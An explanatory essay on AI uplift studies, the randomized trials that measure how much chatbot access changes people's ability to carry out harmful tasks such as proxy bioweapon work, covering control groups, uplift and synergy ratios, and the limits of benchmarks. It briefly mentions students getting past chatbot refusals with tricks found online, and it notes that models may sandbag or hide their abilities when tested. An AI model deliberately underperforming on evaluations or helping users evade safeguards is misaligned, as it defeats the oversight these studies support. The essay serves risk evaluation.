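# Measuring how AI assistance changes people's ability to cause harm

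## What an uplift study compares

An uplift study is an experiment, usually randomized, that measures the effect of access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system on what people can do. Researchers give some people a chatbot or similar system, leave others with the tools they would have had anyway, give everyone the same task and compare the results. In AI safety, the task relates to a serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, but for legal and ethical reasons researchers usually use a harmless stand-in, called a proxy task.

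Uplift studies measure how much more a person can do with a chatbot that answers dangerous questions than with a search engine. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* recounts that early sceptics doubted a language model could give a bad actor any knowledge that a search engine could not already find. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, told the magazine that there is a stark difference between typing a question and receiving the pieces already put together, and hunting for the pieces yourself and probably failing. These points could both be true, since public information can still be beyond most people's ability to find and understand, and a fluent answer can be of little use to someone who cannot act on it. Settling the disagreement requires measuring how much the chatbot adds.

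Much of the knowledge at issue is dual-use, meaning it serves medicine, energy or computer security but could also be used to cause harm. Because scientists publish this knowledge, a would-be attacker without AI rarely starts from nothing. Any estimate of what AI contributes has to subtract what the attacker could already do without it.

### Two groups and the gap between them

Uplift is the change that access to AI causes in what a person can do, compared with what they could do using the tools they would otherwise have. It can be zero or negative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives internet access alone as the typical point of comparison. The control group has only internet access, and the assisted group also has the AI.

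The control group provides a counterfactual, an estimate of how the assisted participants would have done without the AI. A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, either with the AI or without it, so researchers use other people's results for the comparison. This works only if the two groups are similar to begin with. If volunteers chose their own group, the most skilled or most motivated might all pick the AI, and their skill would then look like uplift. Researchers therefore assign participants at random, which spreads such differences fairly evenly across the groups if there are enough participants.

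Gipiškis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that a baseline score, taken by testing people without the AI before testing them with it, is no substitute for a randomized control group. Testing the same people twice can save money, but they may do better the second time simply because they have had practice.

A small invented example shows why the counterfactual matters so much. Suppose that 100 people with a chatbot try to grow a harmless bacterium in a laboratory, and 40 of them succeed. On its own that figure tells us very little. Now add a control group of 100 people with ordinary internet access:

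- If 5 of them succeed, the AI accounts for about 35 of the 40 successes in the assisted group.
- If 38 succeed, it accounts for about 2, a gap small enough to be luck.
- If 50 succeed, the chatbot seems to have got in the way, and uplift is minus 10 percentage points.

The assisted group did equally well in every case. (Dividing one rate by the other, instead of subtracting, gives the uplift ratio, which is 8 in the first case and close to 1 in the second.)

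Danger can still be high when uplift is low. If 38 people in 100 could complete a truly harmful task with a search engine, that would be alarming, but withholding the chatbot would barely reduce the danger.

### Benchmarks, red teaming and threat models

Most safety testing of AI models has no control group. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI systems, normally without human participants. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts on a benchmark about troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. This result doesn't show whether a novice, someone with little or no training in the field, would ask o3 the right questions, notice a wrong answer, or have the manual skill to carry out a right one.

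In red teaming, experts try to get harmful output from a model, using trickery if necessary. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) points out that these exercises end as soon as the harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely compare the results with what a motivated person could do using ordinary web search. Red teaming can show that a model will give a dangerous answer, but not whether that answer would help an attacker.

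Red teams test a model's safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that keep it from helping with harmful requests. Researchers running an uplift study also have to choose whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off. Testing with them on measures how much the product as sold helps a user, while testing with them off measures how much the model could help someone who had found a way around the safeguards or had removed them from a downloaded model with public weights. The two results could differ a great deal, so a study is hard to interpret when its safeguards aren't reported.

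A result also needs a threat model, which states who might cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says the threat models common among large developers are that their products help someone build biological weapons, help someone carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research itself. Each of these leaves a lot to specify. Transformer asks whether the typical American mass shooter, a man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise, would use a bioweapon if he had the chance, or whether he would first need a doctorate in biochemistry and an equipped laboratory. A study of the first possibility should recruit novices, while a study of how AI changes what a trained biologist can do should recruit experts, people with professional or doctoral training, and may get quite different results. Bengio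 and colleagues say it is still debated which of these groups AI mainly empowers.

An uplift study measures a change in people's ability to cause harm, but it doesn't measure whether they intend to. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that having the skills to use a biological weapon does not necessarily mean wanting to use one. Estimating risk therefore also requires a judgement about how many people would try, which no trial with volunteers can supply.

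### Marginal risk

The comparison with existing tools was already part of the dispute over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, modify and run. Opponents of open release pointed to the material these models could be made to produce, and defenders replied that the same material was on the internet. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a policy brief that proposed both sides think in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add relative to closed models or existing technologies.

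Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built that suggestion into a procedure with six steps, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst should:

1. identify the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources;
2. establish how much of the risk exists without open models;
3. describe the defences already in place;
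4. present evidence of what the models add;
5. consider how hard it would be to defend against that addition;
6. spell out the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough on its own to show an increase in marginal risk, but not that the six were wrong.

They examined two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but open models could be tuned to depict a specific person and were much easier for non-experts to use.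 The existence of an older tool therefore doesn't by itself show that the marginal risk is low. The judgment about software vulnerabilities dates from early 2024 and may no longer hold. By August 2026, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some developers were reporting that their evaluations could no longer rule out a "high" level of cyber risk.

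The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that studies of marginal risk are often called "uplift studies". The two ideas are close, but marginal risk is broader because it includes defences and the harm that already occurs. An uplift study mostly provides evidence for the fourth of the six steps.

Marginal risk is an awkward guide to decisions because the point of comparison can move. In the invented laboratory task, there were 5 successes in 100 with the internet alone. Suppose a first chatbot raises this to 10, its successor to 15, and so on. Each release adds only 5 percentage points to its predecessor's rate, and perhaps none of these increases looks serious. After seven releases, however, the rate is 40%, which is 35 points higher than with the internet alone. The 2025 report calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and proposes that companies or regulators set a tolerable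 level of total risk before weighing increments. Bengio and colleagues repeat the concern in the 2026 edition. A study can avoid part of the problem by keeping the internet-only control group from one model to the next, though that comparison becomes less realistic as people come to use AI for everything they once looked up.

### From a classroom exercise to controlled studies

One of the best-known early attempts to find out whether chatbots help people cause harm had no control group. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate-level training in the sciences did not take part. Each group had one hour, one computer and a range of chatbots,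 including GPT-4 with a limit of 25 questions. The groups tried to get the chatbots to guide them towards causing a pandemic, and the paper is based on what they reported finding at the end.

Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic-capable agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents. The exercise is too weak to support that conclusion. No group worked without chatbots, so we can't tell how far the same people would have got with an hour of searching. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is unclear how much of what they found came from the chatbots. And nobody tested whether they could carry out any of the steps they had read about. Soice and colleagues acknowledged much of this, calling the work a qualitative classroom exercise, "not a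 rigorous set of pre-registered experiments", and accepting that chatbots could not yet enable a non-expert to cause a pandemic.

As red teaming, the exercise also showed that the safeguards of 2023 were weak. This finding is better supported because it needs no comparison group. The chatbots gave most of their answers without refusing. Two groups got past the occasional refusals with tricks that were easy to find online, and the third group met no refusals.

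Controlled studies from RAND and OpenAI followed in early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues cite both as finding no significant uplift over internet access. Results since then have been less uniform, and Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence of real-world uplift as mixed. Demand for better evidence has grown. The *Singapore Consensus* lists uplift studies among the research priorities for biological misuse. Multiple developers now report that they can no longer rule out "high" risk in that field.

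### A disputed word

Some researchers dislike the term "uplift" because it implies improvement. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call it a misnomer because not every study finds that AI access improves performance, and they cite a trial of software developers by Becker and colleagues as a counterexample. Their paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (an RCT is a randomized controlled trial), draws on interviews with 16 people who have experience running uplift studies. Gipiškis and colleagues go further, arguing that a word that treats improvement as the expected outcome can bias how researchers design, analyse and report a study. They prefer "treatment effect", the standard statistical term, which covers a gain, a loss or no change.

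They also complain that organisations mean different things by "uplift". A RAND paper counted any increase in human performance from AI access as uplift. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tied uplift studies to bad actors and harmful tasks. Anthropic used the word in a similar sense, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but didn't define a method. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another, with no human participants. A policymaker who compared "uplift" figures from these sources could be comparing unrelated quantities.

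Uplift studies can measure risk or productivity. Of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, seven looked in some capacity at worst-case misuse. Other uplift studies test whether AI helps people such as programmers or lawyers with legitimate work. The basic design is the same, but people interpret the results differently. An employer wants to know how AI affects the typical worker and hopes for a large effect. Someone worried about misuse cares more about what a few determined people could achieve, which an average can hide.

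Gipiškis and colleagues propose that researchers state in each claim the population, the task, the AI access they assigned, the comparison condition, the period of the study, and the estimated change with its margin of uncertainty. This would probably prevent most of the confusion, whatever name people use. Paskov and colleagues keep the term "human uplift study" because, they say, it has become the consensus label in AI policy. They apply it to studies whatever the direction of the result.

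## The case for testing people together with AI

Uplift studies are slower and more expensive than benchmarks, so their supporters have to show that benchmarks miss something important. Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology make the most direct attempt. They argue that asking whether a model increases the harm its users can do is more useful than asking whether it ever produces dangerous content, which is what safety researchers mostly ask. They want developers to treat harmful uplift as a core safety measure and report it as routinely as benchmark scores.

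### What the usual tests leave out

They criticize benchmarks partly because the scores can mislead. A model may deliberately underperform during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Scores on safety benchmarks also tend to rise as models become more capable in general, so a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Even an accurate score comes from a fixed set of questions. A real user who gets a confusing answer can ask again, add detail or try another approach, and a test without a user can't show what twenty such exchanges would produce.

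Some tests involve people only as judges. To assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, Google asked experts whether two Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions. The assessment did not measure whether the models changed what the experts themselves could do. Judges also disagree, particularly in biosecurity, where experts differ widely on how much risk AI adds.

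Red teaming ends once the harmful text appears, and it also leaves little public record. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that many of these exercises happen in private and that the public sees only a short summary in a system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model.

The best support for testing people together with AI comes from the developers' own promises. OpenAI has said it will track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic has said it will identify whether its models "significantly help" people deploy weapons of this kind. Both promises are about the difference a model makes to what a person can do. Benchmark scores and red-team transcripts don't measure that difference, so developers who rely on them have to infer it.

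Vaccaro and colleagues show that the usual tests don't measure uplift, but they don't show how well those tests predict it. To find out, researchers would need models with both benchmark scores and trustworthy uplift results.

An open review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, praises the proposal but objects that it treats a harmful task as a single unit, when a model might help with a series of innocent-looking steps or over several weeks of persistent work. The point about persistence is only partly fair, since Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers to vary how much practice participants get with the model. The point about innocent-looking steps is harder to answer, because testing for that kind of help would take a long task and a lot of participants' time, making uplift studies even more expensive.

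### Nine public evaluations

Vaccaro and colleagues compiled a table of nine public evaluations to show how rarely anyone has measured harmful uplift well. Anthropic ran five and Meta ran two. All but one of the nine concern biological, chemical or similar weapons. Four give no sample size, and only OpenAI released its data.

Most of the known samples are small. OpenAI tested 100 participants, but only 25 in each condition. One of Anthropic's evaluations had 24 participants, with eight in each condition. Four of the nine evaluations report the effect only as not significant, without a figure, meaning that chance could plausibly explain any difference between the groups.

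The missing details make even the published figures hard to use. One row of the table, from the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives a statistically significant uplift ratio of 2.1 for drafting a plan to acquire bioweapons. Another row, from the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a non-significant ratio of 1.5 on what the table describes as the same task. The participants or the scoring may have differed, or the gap may be due to chance, but readers can't tell which because neither row includes a sample size.

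This problem affects more than one developer. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, convenes a working group with Concordia AI for organisations that evaluate models in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI warns that different methods can make findings about the same model look inconsistent, which weakens the evidence governments rely on.

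The table supports the complaint about poor reporting, but it isn't enough to determine whether AI gives uplift. It contains only nine numerical ratios, which come from different tasks and models and range from 0.94 (slightly worse with AI) to 2.5.

### The same idea from the side of benefit

Other researchers have argued for human-AI testing on economic grounds. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. They worry that if researchers score models on how well they do human tasks by themselves, developers will build models that replace people instead of models that make people more productive.

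On their project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, they borrow a formula from economics, the production function:

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Here Y is performance on the task, K is the computing budget, L is minutes of human time, and i is the model under test. Setting K to zero gives the person alone, setting L to zero gives the AI alone, and any other combination gives the team. The slope of the function shows how much one more minute of human time, or a little more computing, would add. This would be useful to know for a harmful task too, because if extra human time added almost nothing to a successful attempt, the attacker would hardly be contributing. The lab describes its own centaur evaluations as still in preparation, so there are no results to organise this way yet.

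Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, share the worry about replacement. They also think benchmarks without people neglect the abilities that make a good collaborator, such as asking a clarifying question, admitting uncertainty or helping someone learn. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make a team of people and AI less effective, because people struggle to predict how a very complex model will behave.

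They also cite tests for dangerous capabilities as an example of good practice, arguing that these already evaluate a person and an AI as a team. Uplift studies do, but much of the testing involves no user. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of the biological-risk evaluations in Anthropic's model cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's.

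Kulveit and colleagues don't want to abandon tests of AI alone. They propose three tiers:

1. benchmarks of the AI alone, for cheap screening of basic capabilities;
2. tests with substitutes for real users, such as AI models that simulate them, while developers are still refining a system;
3. trials with real participants, for systems close to release.

The second tier looks the weakest, and they accept that simulated users probably underrepresent human biases, fatigue, emotions and diversity. For a first trial of the third tier, they suggest giving programmers real problems from open-source software. Some would work alone and others with an AI, either live or by handing work back and forth, and the AI would also attempt the problems by itself. Researchers would test participants without AI before and after the session to see whether they had learned anything. These tests would also be useful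 in a misuse study, because someone who has learned a skill from a chatbot keeps it after losing access.

All three papers propose comparing the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Without testing the AI alone, researchers can't detect synergy, which is when a person with AI does better than either alone. Haupt and Brynjolfsson want technology that keeps human work valuable, and Kulveit and colleagues also want AI that is better at cooperating. Both groups would therefore welcome a large gain, but Vaccaro and colleagues would treat it as a warning.

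This difference affects how researchers should design a study. Vaccaro and colleagues doubt that findings about ordinary work apply to misuse, where people hide their methods, exploit weaknesses in systems and may be far more determined than a typical user. Studies can also differ in what they compare. In a plain-language summary, Haupt and Brynjolfsson suggest letting many people do a writing or coding task with different AI models and comparing the outcomes. A buyer could use the results to choose a model, but they wouldn't show how much any of the models had added unless a control group did the task without AI.

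The aims can also conflict. If developers start training models to score well with human partners, as Kulveit and colleagues hope, the models would presumably get better at noticing what a beginner has misunderstood and explaining what to do next. Novice attackers need the same help, so better teamwork on useful tasks would probably also increase harmful uplift unless the safeguards held.

Researchers have begun to test people and AI together. *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding benchmark, uses tasks designed to be too hard for current models alone and very inefficient for people alone. This is a sensible way to study collaboration, but it builds the benefit of working together into the tasks. A misuse study must allow for the possibility that the AI adds nothing, so researchers can't choose its tasks this way.

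*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models did work themselves with how well they assisted a worker. The two rankings were only modestly correlated. The model that came first at doing the work lost at assisting on five of seven tasks. On three tasks the unaided worker beat every assisted one, and only one model's guidance was better on average than no guidance. The paper applies its findings to systems of several AI agents as well as to people using AI, so this is evidence about guidance in general more than about human users. It still provides some of the evidence that Vaccaro and colleagues' argument lacks, because it suggests that a model's own score can be a poor predictor of how well it helps.

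### What people who run uplift studies report

The position papers mostly describe what uplift studies should look like, while Paskov and colleagues interviewed people who had run them. They found candidates first in published studies and then through recommendations from the people they contacted. Of the 53 they approached, 16 agreed to an interview in July or August 2025. The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes, and two researchers independently labelled the themes in each transcript.

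The conversations covered 16 studies, all but one randomized. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. That median is larger than any sample in the table of nine evaluations, but the two sets aren't equivalent, because only seven of the 16 studies were about misuse. The rest covered subjects such as medicine and software engineering. Nine were public and four were under review. The interviewees didn't expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons.

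Sixteen people is a small sample, though the field is also small, and later interviewees often recommended people already on the list. A bigger limitation is that 14 of the 16 worked at US institutions and only one worked for an AI company, despite several attempts to reach more. Anthropic and Meta ran seven of the nine evaluations in the table, so we can learn little from the interviews about how misuse testing is done at the companies that do much of it.

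Paskov and colleagues sorted what interviewees told them into nine problems. Most have precedents in trials in other fields, but the possibility that the model changes during the study is largely specific to AI. One interviewee noticed that a publicly available model had started refusing more requests, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. Another complained that model cards often omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something at length, which matches the gaps in the table.

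These interviewees have invested in the method, which makes their account of its faults more credible. But interviews can't show how often each fault occurs or how badly it distorts the results. One fault, which is also the main argument for benchmarks, is that researchers have to recruit new participants to test a different model. Describing reviewers who ask how another model would have done, an interviewee said, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run."

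### The reply from defenders of benchmarks

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* is a defence of benchmarks from an organisation that develops them. It accepts that a well-run uplift study is stronger evidence, and disputes only whether decisions can wait for one. It ranks the evidence on biological risk in four tiers, from weakest to strongest:

1. theoretical arguments, such as reasoning from the failures of past bioweapons programmes;
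2. evaluations of the AI alone, including benchmarks;
3. uplift studies of practical laboratory work;
4. real attacks or near misses involving AI.

Nobody wants to wait for evidence from a real attack, and even an attack might not show whether AI increases people's ability to cause harm, because investigators would still have to work out whether the attacker would have succeeded without AI.

SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. A laboratory uplift study with enough participants costs millions. Safety researchers might manage one a year, which is too slow to cover every new model. Epoch AI adds that only benchmark results can easily be compared over time and between companies, although models quickly score too high for a benchmark to distinguish them.

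Cost is a strong argument against laboratory trials but a weaker one against uplift studies in general. Most of the nine evaluations in the table asked people to write plans or answer questions, which doesn't require a laboratory. These studies are further from the real task, but they still include human participants.

Benchmarks can also help to rule out danger. If a model clearly lacks some knowledge, it probably can't pass it on. This inference depends on good elicitation, meaning that testers have drawn out the model's best performance. SecureBio concedes that a motivated user may get more out of a model than a standard test does, and that a model might recognise a test and hide its abilities. Wrongly judging a model safe would also do much more harm than a false alarm.

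A low score on a test of the model alone is reassuring, but a high score, like o3's in virology, is much less conclusive. The leading models now get fewer of the low scores that could help rule out a risk. An uplift study adds the most when a model scores high.

Uplift studies can also give false reassurance. SecureBio warns that a study may find no effect if it has the wrong participants, too little time or a control group that secretly uses AI. Readers may then conclude there is no risk, when the study could not have detected it. SecureBio judges that only one study so far, a laboratory trial by the research group Active Site, has been large enough.

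A finding of uplift also remains useful for longer than a finding of no uplift. A reader commenting on SecureBio's essay pointed out that if one model gives uplift, its more capable successors presumably do too, and attention can turn to whether their safeguards work. A finding of no uplift may not hold for the next model, so cheap, repeatable tests are most valuable after such a finding.

Both sides want to use uplift studies to find out which benchmarks matter. SecureBio proposes going through participants' chats to see where the AI helped or failed them, then checking whether a benchmark on the same laboratory technique picks up the same strength or weakness. It calls such benchmarks "correlates of uplift", after the immune measurements that vaccine researchers use to estimate protection. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical version:

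U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift, each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers would estimate from past trials. Developers could then forecast a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and run human trials only for spot checks and for models whose forecast uplift exceeds a set threshold.

If this worked, a few expensive trials could support a lot of cheap monitoring. But estimating the weights requires many trials with comparable tasks and published results. The nine ratios in the table are far too few and too varied for that.

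## Comparison groups and the size of the effect

Researchers can combine results from different trials only if they know which groups each trial compared and what its reported effect measures. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study include at least three conditions: the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI, using the interface a real user would have.

Uplift is the difference between how well people do a task with AI and how well they do it alone. Comparing people who use the AI to the AI working alone shows what the people contribute. If the AI does equally well alone, participants may just be passing on its answers. Comparing the AI alone to people alone shows whether someone who lacks a skill could hand over the whole task.

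### A trial with all three conditions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested all three conditions on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. On one benchmark, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with only the internet scored 10%, novices who also had several chatbots scored 41%, and the chatbots alone averaged 41%. Access to AI roughly quadrupled the novices' score, but they did no better than the chatbots' average without them.

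On LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, the assisted novices scored 42% and the AI alone scored 61%. The novices would have scored higher by pasting each question into the AI and copying its answer. An attacker could do the same, so when the AI alone beats the assisted group, the measured uplift understates how much the model could help someone who knows when to trust it.

The AI-alone score depends on which model researchers test and how they test it. Zhang and colleagues' novices could question several models at length, but on the multiple-choice benchmarks the models alone answered from a single prompt without worked examples. Better elicitation might have raised their scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, the assisted novices scored 28%, which was 2.6 times the average model's score but only 1.3 times the best model's. Even the smaller advantage is doubtful,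 because a few participants found questions from this benchmark posted in full online. Studies in a physical laboratory usually have no AI-alone condition, because a chatbot can't carry out the lab work itself.

The person-alone score needs just as much care. Zhang and colleagues report that assisted novices beat unaided experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Readers need such details but often can't find them. In *Position* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines, which are human scores used for comparison with AI models, and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the difference reliably. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, developers should state how many people took part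 in a baseline, how they were recruited, and what qualifications and resources they had. The standard is for benchmarks, but readers of uplift studies need the same information.

### The uplift ratio and the synergy ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues propose two ratios for summarising the three conditions:

U = HAI / H

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

The uplift ratio, U, divides the performance of the person with AI (HAI) by that of the person alone (H), so a value of 1 means that the AI made no difference. The synergy ratio, S, divides HAI by either H or the performance of the AI alone (AI), whichever is larger. A value above 1 means that the person and the AI did better together than either did alone. On the pathogen test, U was about 4 and S about 1, so people with AI did about four times as well as people alone, but only about as well as the AI alone. On LAB-Bench, S was about 0.7, so people with AI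 did worse than the better of the two alone.

If nobody in the control group succeeds, H is zero and the division is impossible. Vaccaro and colleagues treat U as infinite in this case and call it a "novel-capability flag", meaning that the AI has turned someone who couldn't do the task into a real threat. They think this calls for the highest scrutiny.

A new ability deserves attention, but an H of zero is a poor way to detect it. Suppose 2% of people could do a task unaided. A control group of 25 would have no successes about 60% of the time, and in those cases a single success in the assisted group would trigger the flag. A single success among the controls would remove it, even if 90% of the assisted group succeeded. Vaccaro and colleagues define the flag in terms of one user's ability, but a trial measures groups. If the success rate rises from 2% to 8%, roughly six people in every hundred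 can do something they couldn't before, yet U is only 4.

### What the uplift ratio hides

The same result can look large or small depending on how researchers express it. The first two rows below are invented, and the third is the overall result from Zhang and colleagues.

| Control group | Assisted group | Difference | Uplift ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 6 points | 4 | 4.3 |
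| 40% | 80% | 40 points | 2 | 6 |
| about 5% | over 17% | about 12 points | about 3.5 | 4.16 |

The uplift ratio is 4 for the rise from 2% to 8% and only 2 for the rise from 40% to 80%, but among 100 people the first rise produces 6 extra successes and the second produces 40. The odds ratio is also higher for the second rise. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 80 to 20, or 4. Zhang and colleagues describe assisted novices as "4.16× more accurate", but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5.

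The control group's success rate also limits how large the uplift ratio, U, can be. When 40% of the control group succeed, U can't exceed 2.5, because at most 100% of the assisted group can succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues give a U of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety. If more than 20% of people can do the task without AI, U can't reach 5, however many attackers the AI helps.

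The ratio is still worth reporting because, when a proxy is easier than the real task, it may carry over better than the difference, as long as AI doesn't affect the steps the proxy leaves out. Suppose a real attack requires everything in the proxy task plus a further step that succeeds one time in a hundred, with or without AI. A rise from 2% to 8% on the proxy then becomes a rise from 0.02% to 0.08% in reality. The difference is a hundred times smaller, but the ratio, U, is still 4.

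Rubric scores cause a more serious problem, because a ratio only makes sense if zero means "none". This is true of a count of successes, but a rubric's designer chooses where its scale starts. Vaccaro and colleagues include quality scores on a subjective scale, and argue that U allows meaningful comparison across studies because it has no units. Suppose graders give the control group's plans an average of 20 points and the assisted group's 40, so that U is 2. If the rubric had also given every plan 20 points for being complete and readable, the averages would be 40 and 60, and U would be 1.5, even though the plans and the effect of the AI would be the same.

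Vaccaro and colleagues compiled a table of nine evaluations, in which eight of the nine numerical ratios come from task scores or viability scores. Ranking the ratios by size, or setting a single threshold for all of them, assumes that a score of zero means the same thing on every rubric, which nobody has shown.

Reporting the absolute difference as well would partly fix this. In the rubric example, the difference is 20 points with or without the extra marks. For tasks that people either complete or fail, the difference gives the number of extra successes per hundred people, and it can be calculated even when H is zero. But it depends on the rubric's scale, because doubling every mark doubles the difference and doesn't change the ratio.

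In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Gipiškis and colleagues recommend reporting the effect both in its original units and in a standardized form, with a margin of uncertainty. One common standardized form divides the difference by how widely individual scores vary, so that the result doesn't depend on the scale's length. However, the same gain then looks bigger among participants who are similar to one another. The simplest safeguard is to publish every group's score, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need. Even then, results from rubrics that reward different things can't be compared.

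### What the control group can use

Control participants are supposed to have the tools they would otherwise use, but search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to search with Google's "Web" tab, which omits the summaries. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked all known AI tools for the control group in the Active Site laboratory trial.

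A trial that removes AI from the control group's internet measures everything that AI adds. If the controls kept the AI summaries, the trial would measure what a chatbot adds to an internet that already contains some AI, and the effect would probably be smaller. A government asking how much AI as a whole has changed the threat needs the AI-free control group, while a developer deciding whether to release one more chatbot may learn more from a control group that keeps the summaries. Including both control groups would answer both questions but require about 50% more participants.

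The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed described a wide range of control groups, some with access to human experts or other software. One pointed out that programmers already had code completion before Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The interviewees suggested that researchers name the technology that AI replaces and agree on standard sets of tools for common settings. This would make trials easier to compare, but a standard set would soon go out of date and might not suit a particular decision.

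The reading material participants get can affect a study's result as much as the software they get. In a long virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave all the novices the published paper that described the underlying method. The control group averaged 58% and the assisted group 53%. This was the only one of eight benchmarks on which the assisted group didn't do better. They suspect that the paper had already supplied what the AI would have helped people find. They can't be sure, because they also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and the models refused some requests.

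The AI should be the only thing the assisted group has that the control group doesn't. If the assisted group also gets training or a better screen layout, the effects of these can be mistaken for uplift from the AI. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using chatbots before assigning them to groups. Gipiškis and colleagues suggest giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off. However, this means researchers have to build and test a second interface, and the control group works with something nobody would use in real life.

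### Having access to AI and using it

Participants who are randomly assigned access to an AI still choose how much to use it. In the eight-week Active Site trial, participants' use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

Gipiškis and colleagues recommend that the main analysis compare all participants by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the AI (an intention-to-treat analysis). This preserves the benefit of randomization and measures the effect of access, which is useful for deciding whether to make a model available to people like the participants. But it can understate the effect on someone who uses the model heavily, as a determined attacker presumably would.

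Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't reliably show how much the AI helps, because participants choose how much to use it. In the Active Site trial, heavier users weren't significantly more successful at growing cells. The AI may not have helped them, or struggling participants may have asked it more questions.

Gipiškis and colleagues suggest a second calculation as a check, the complier average causal effect. It estimates the effect on people who use the AI when they have access to it and don't when they lack it. In its simplest form it is:

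effect of use = difference between the groups / (share of assisted group using AI − share of control group using AI)

If the assisted group scores 12 points higher, and 60% of it used the AI while no controls did, the estimated effect of use is 12 / 0.6, or 20 points. This calculation assumes that access has no effect on people who don't use the AI. It also requires a definition of use, and Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks. Under that definition, someone who used it on 70% of tasks would count as a non-user despite probably getting a lot of help, and the calculation would exaggerate the effect.

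Researchers sometimes analyze only the participants who followed the study plan. Hong and colleagues did this alongside their main analysis, mostly by excluding people who attended fewer than 35 of the 39 sessions. In the cell-growing task, the assisted group led by 13.5 percentage points among all participants and by 17 among those who remained after the exclusions. The second figure is harder to interpret because attendance came after assignment to groups, so access to AI could have affected who kept coming. If it did, the remaining groups may have differed in other ways too.

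### Models that change during a study

Paskov and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can change during a study. If participants use different versions at the same time, the assisted group isn't receiving a single treatment, which makes the comparison unreliable. If the model changes for everyone at once, the comparison can still be valid, but the result describes a changing system over a particular period. Either change is unlikely in a one-hour exercise but may occur in a trial that lasts months.

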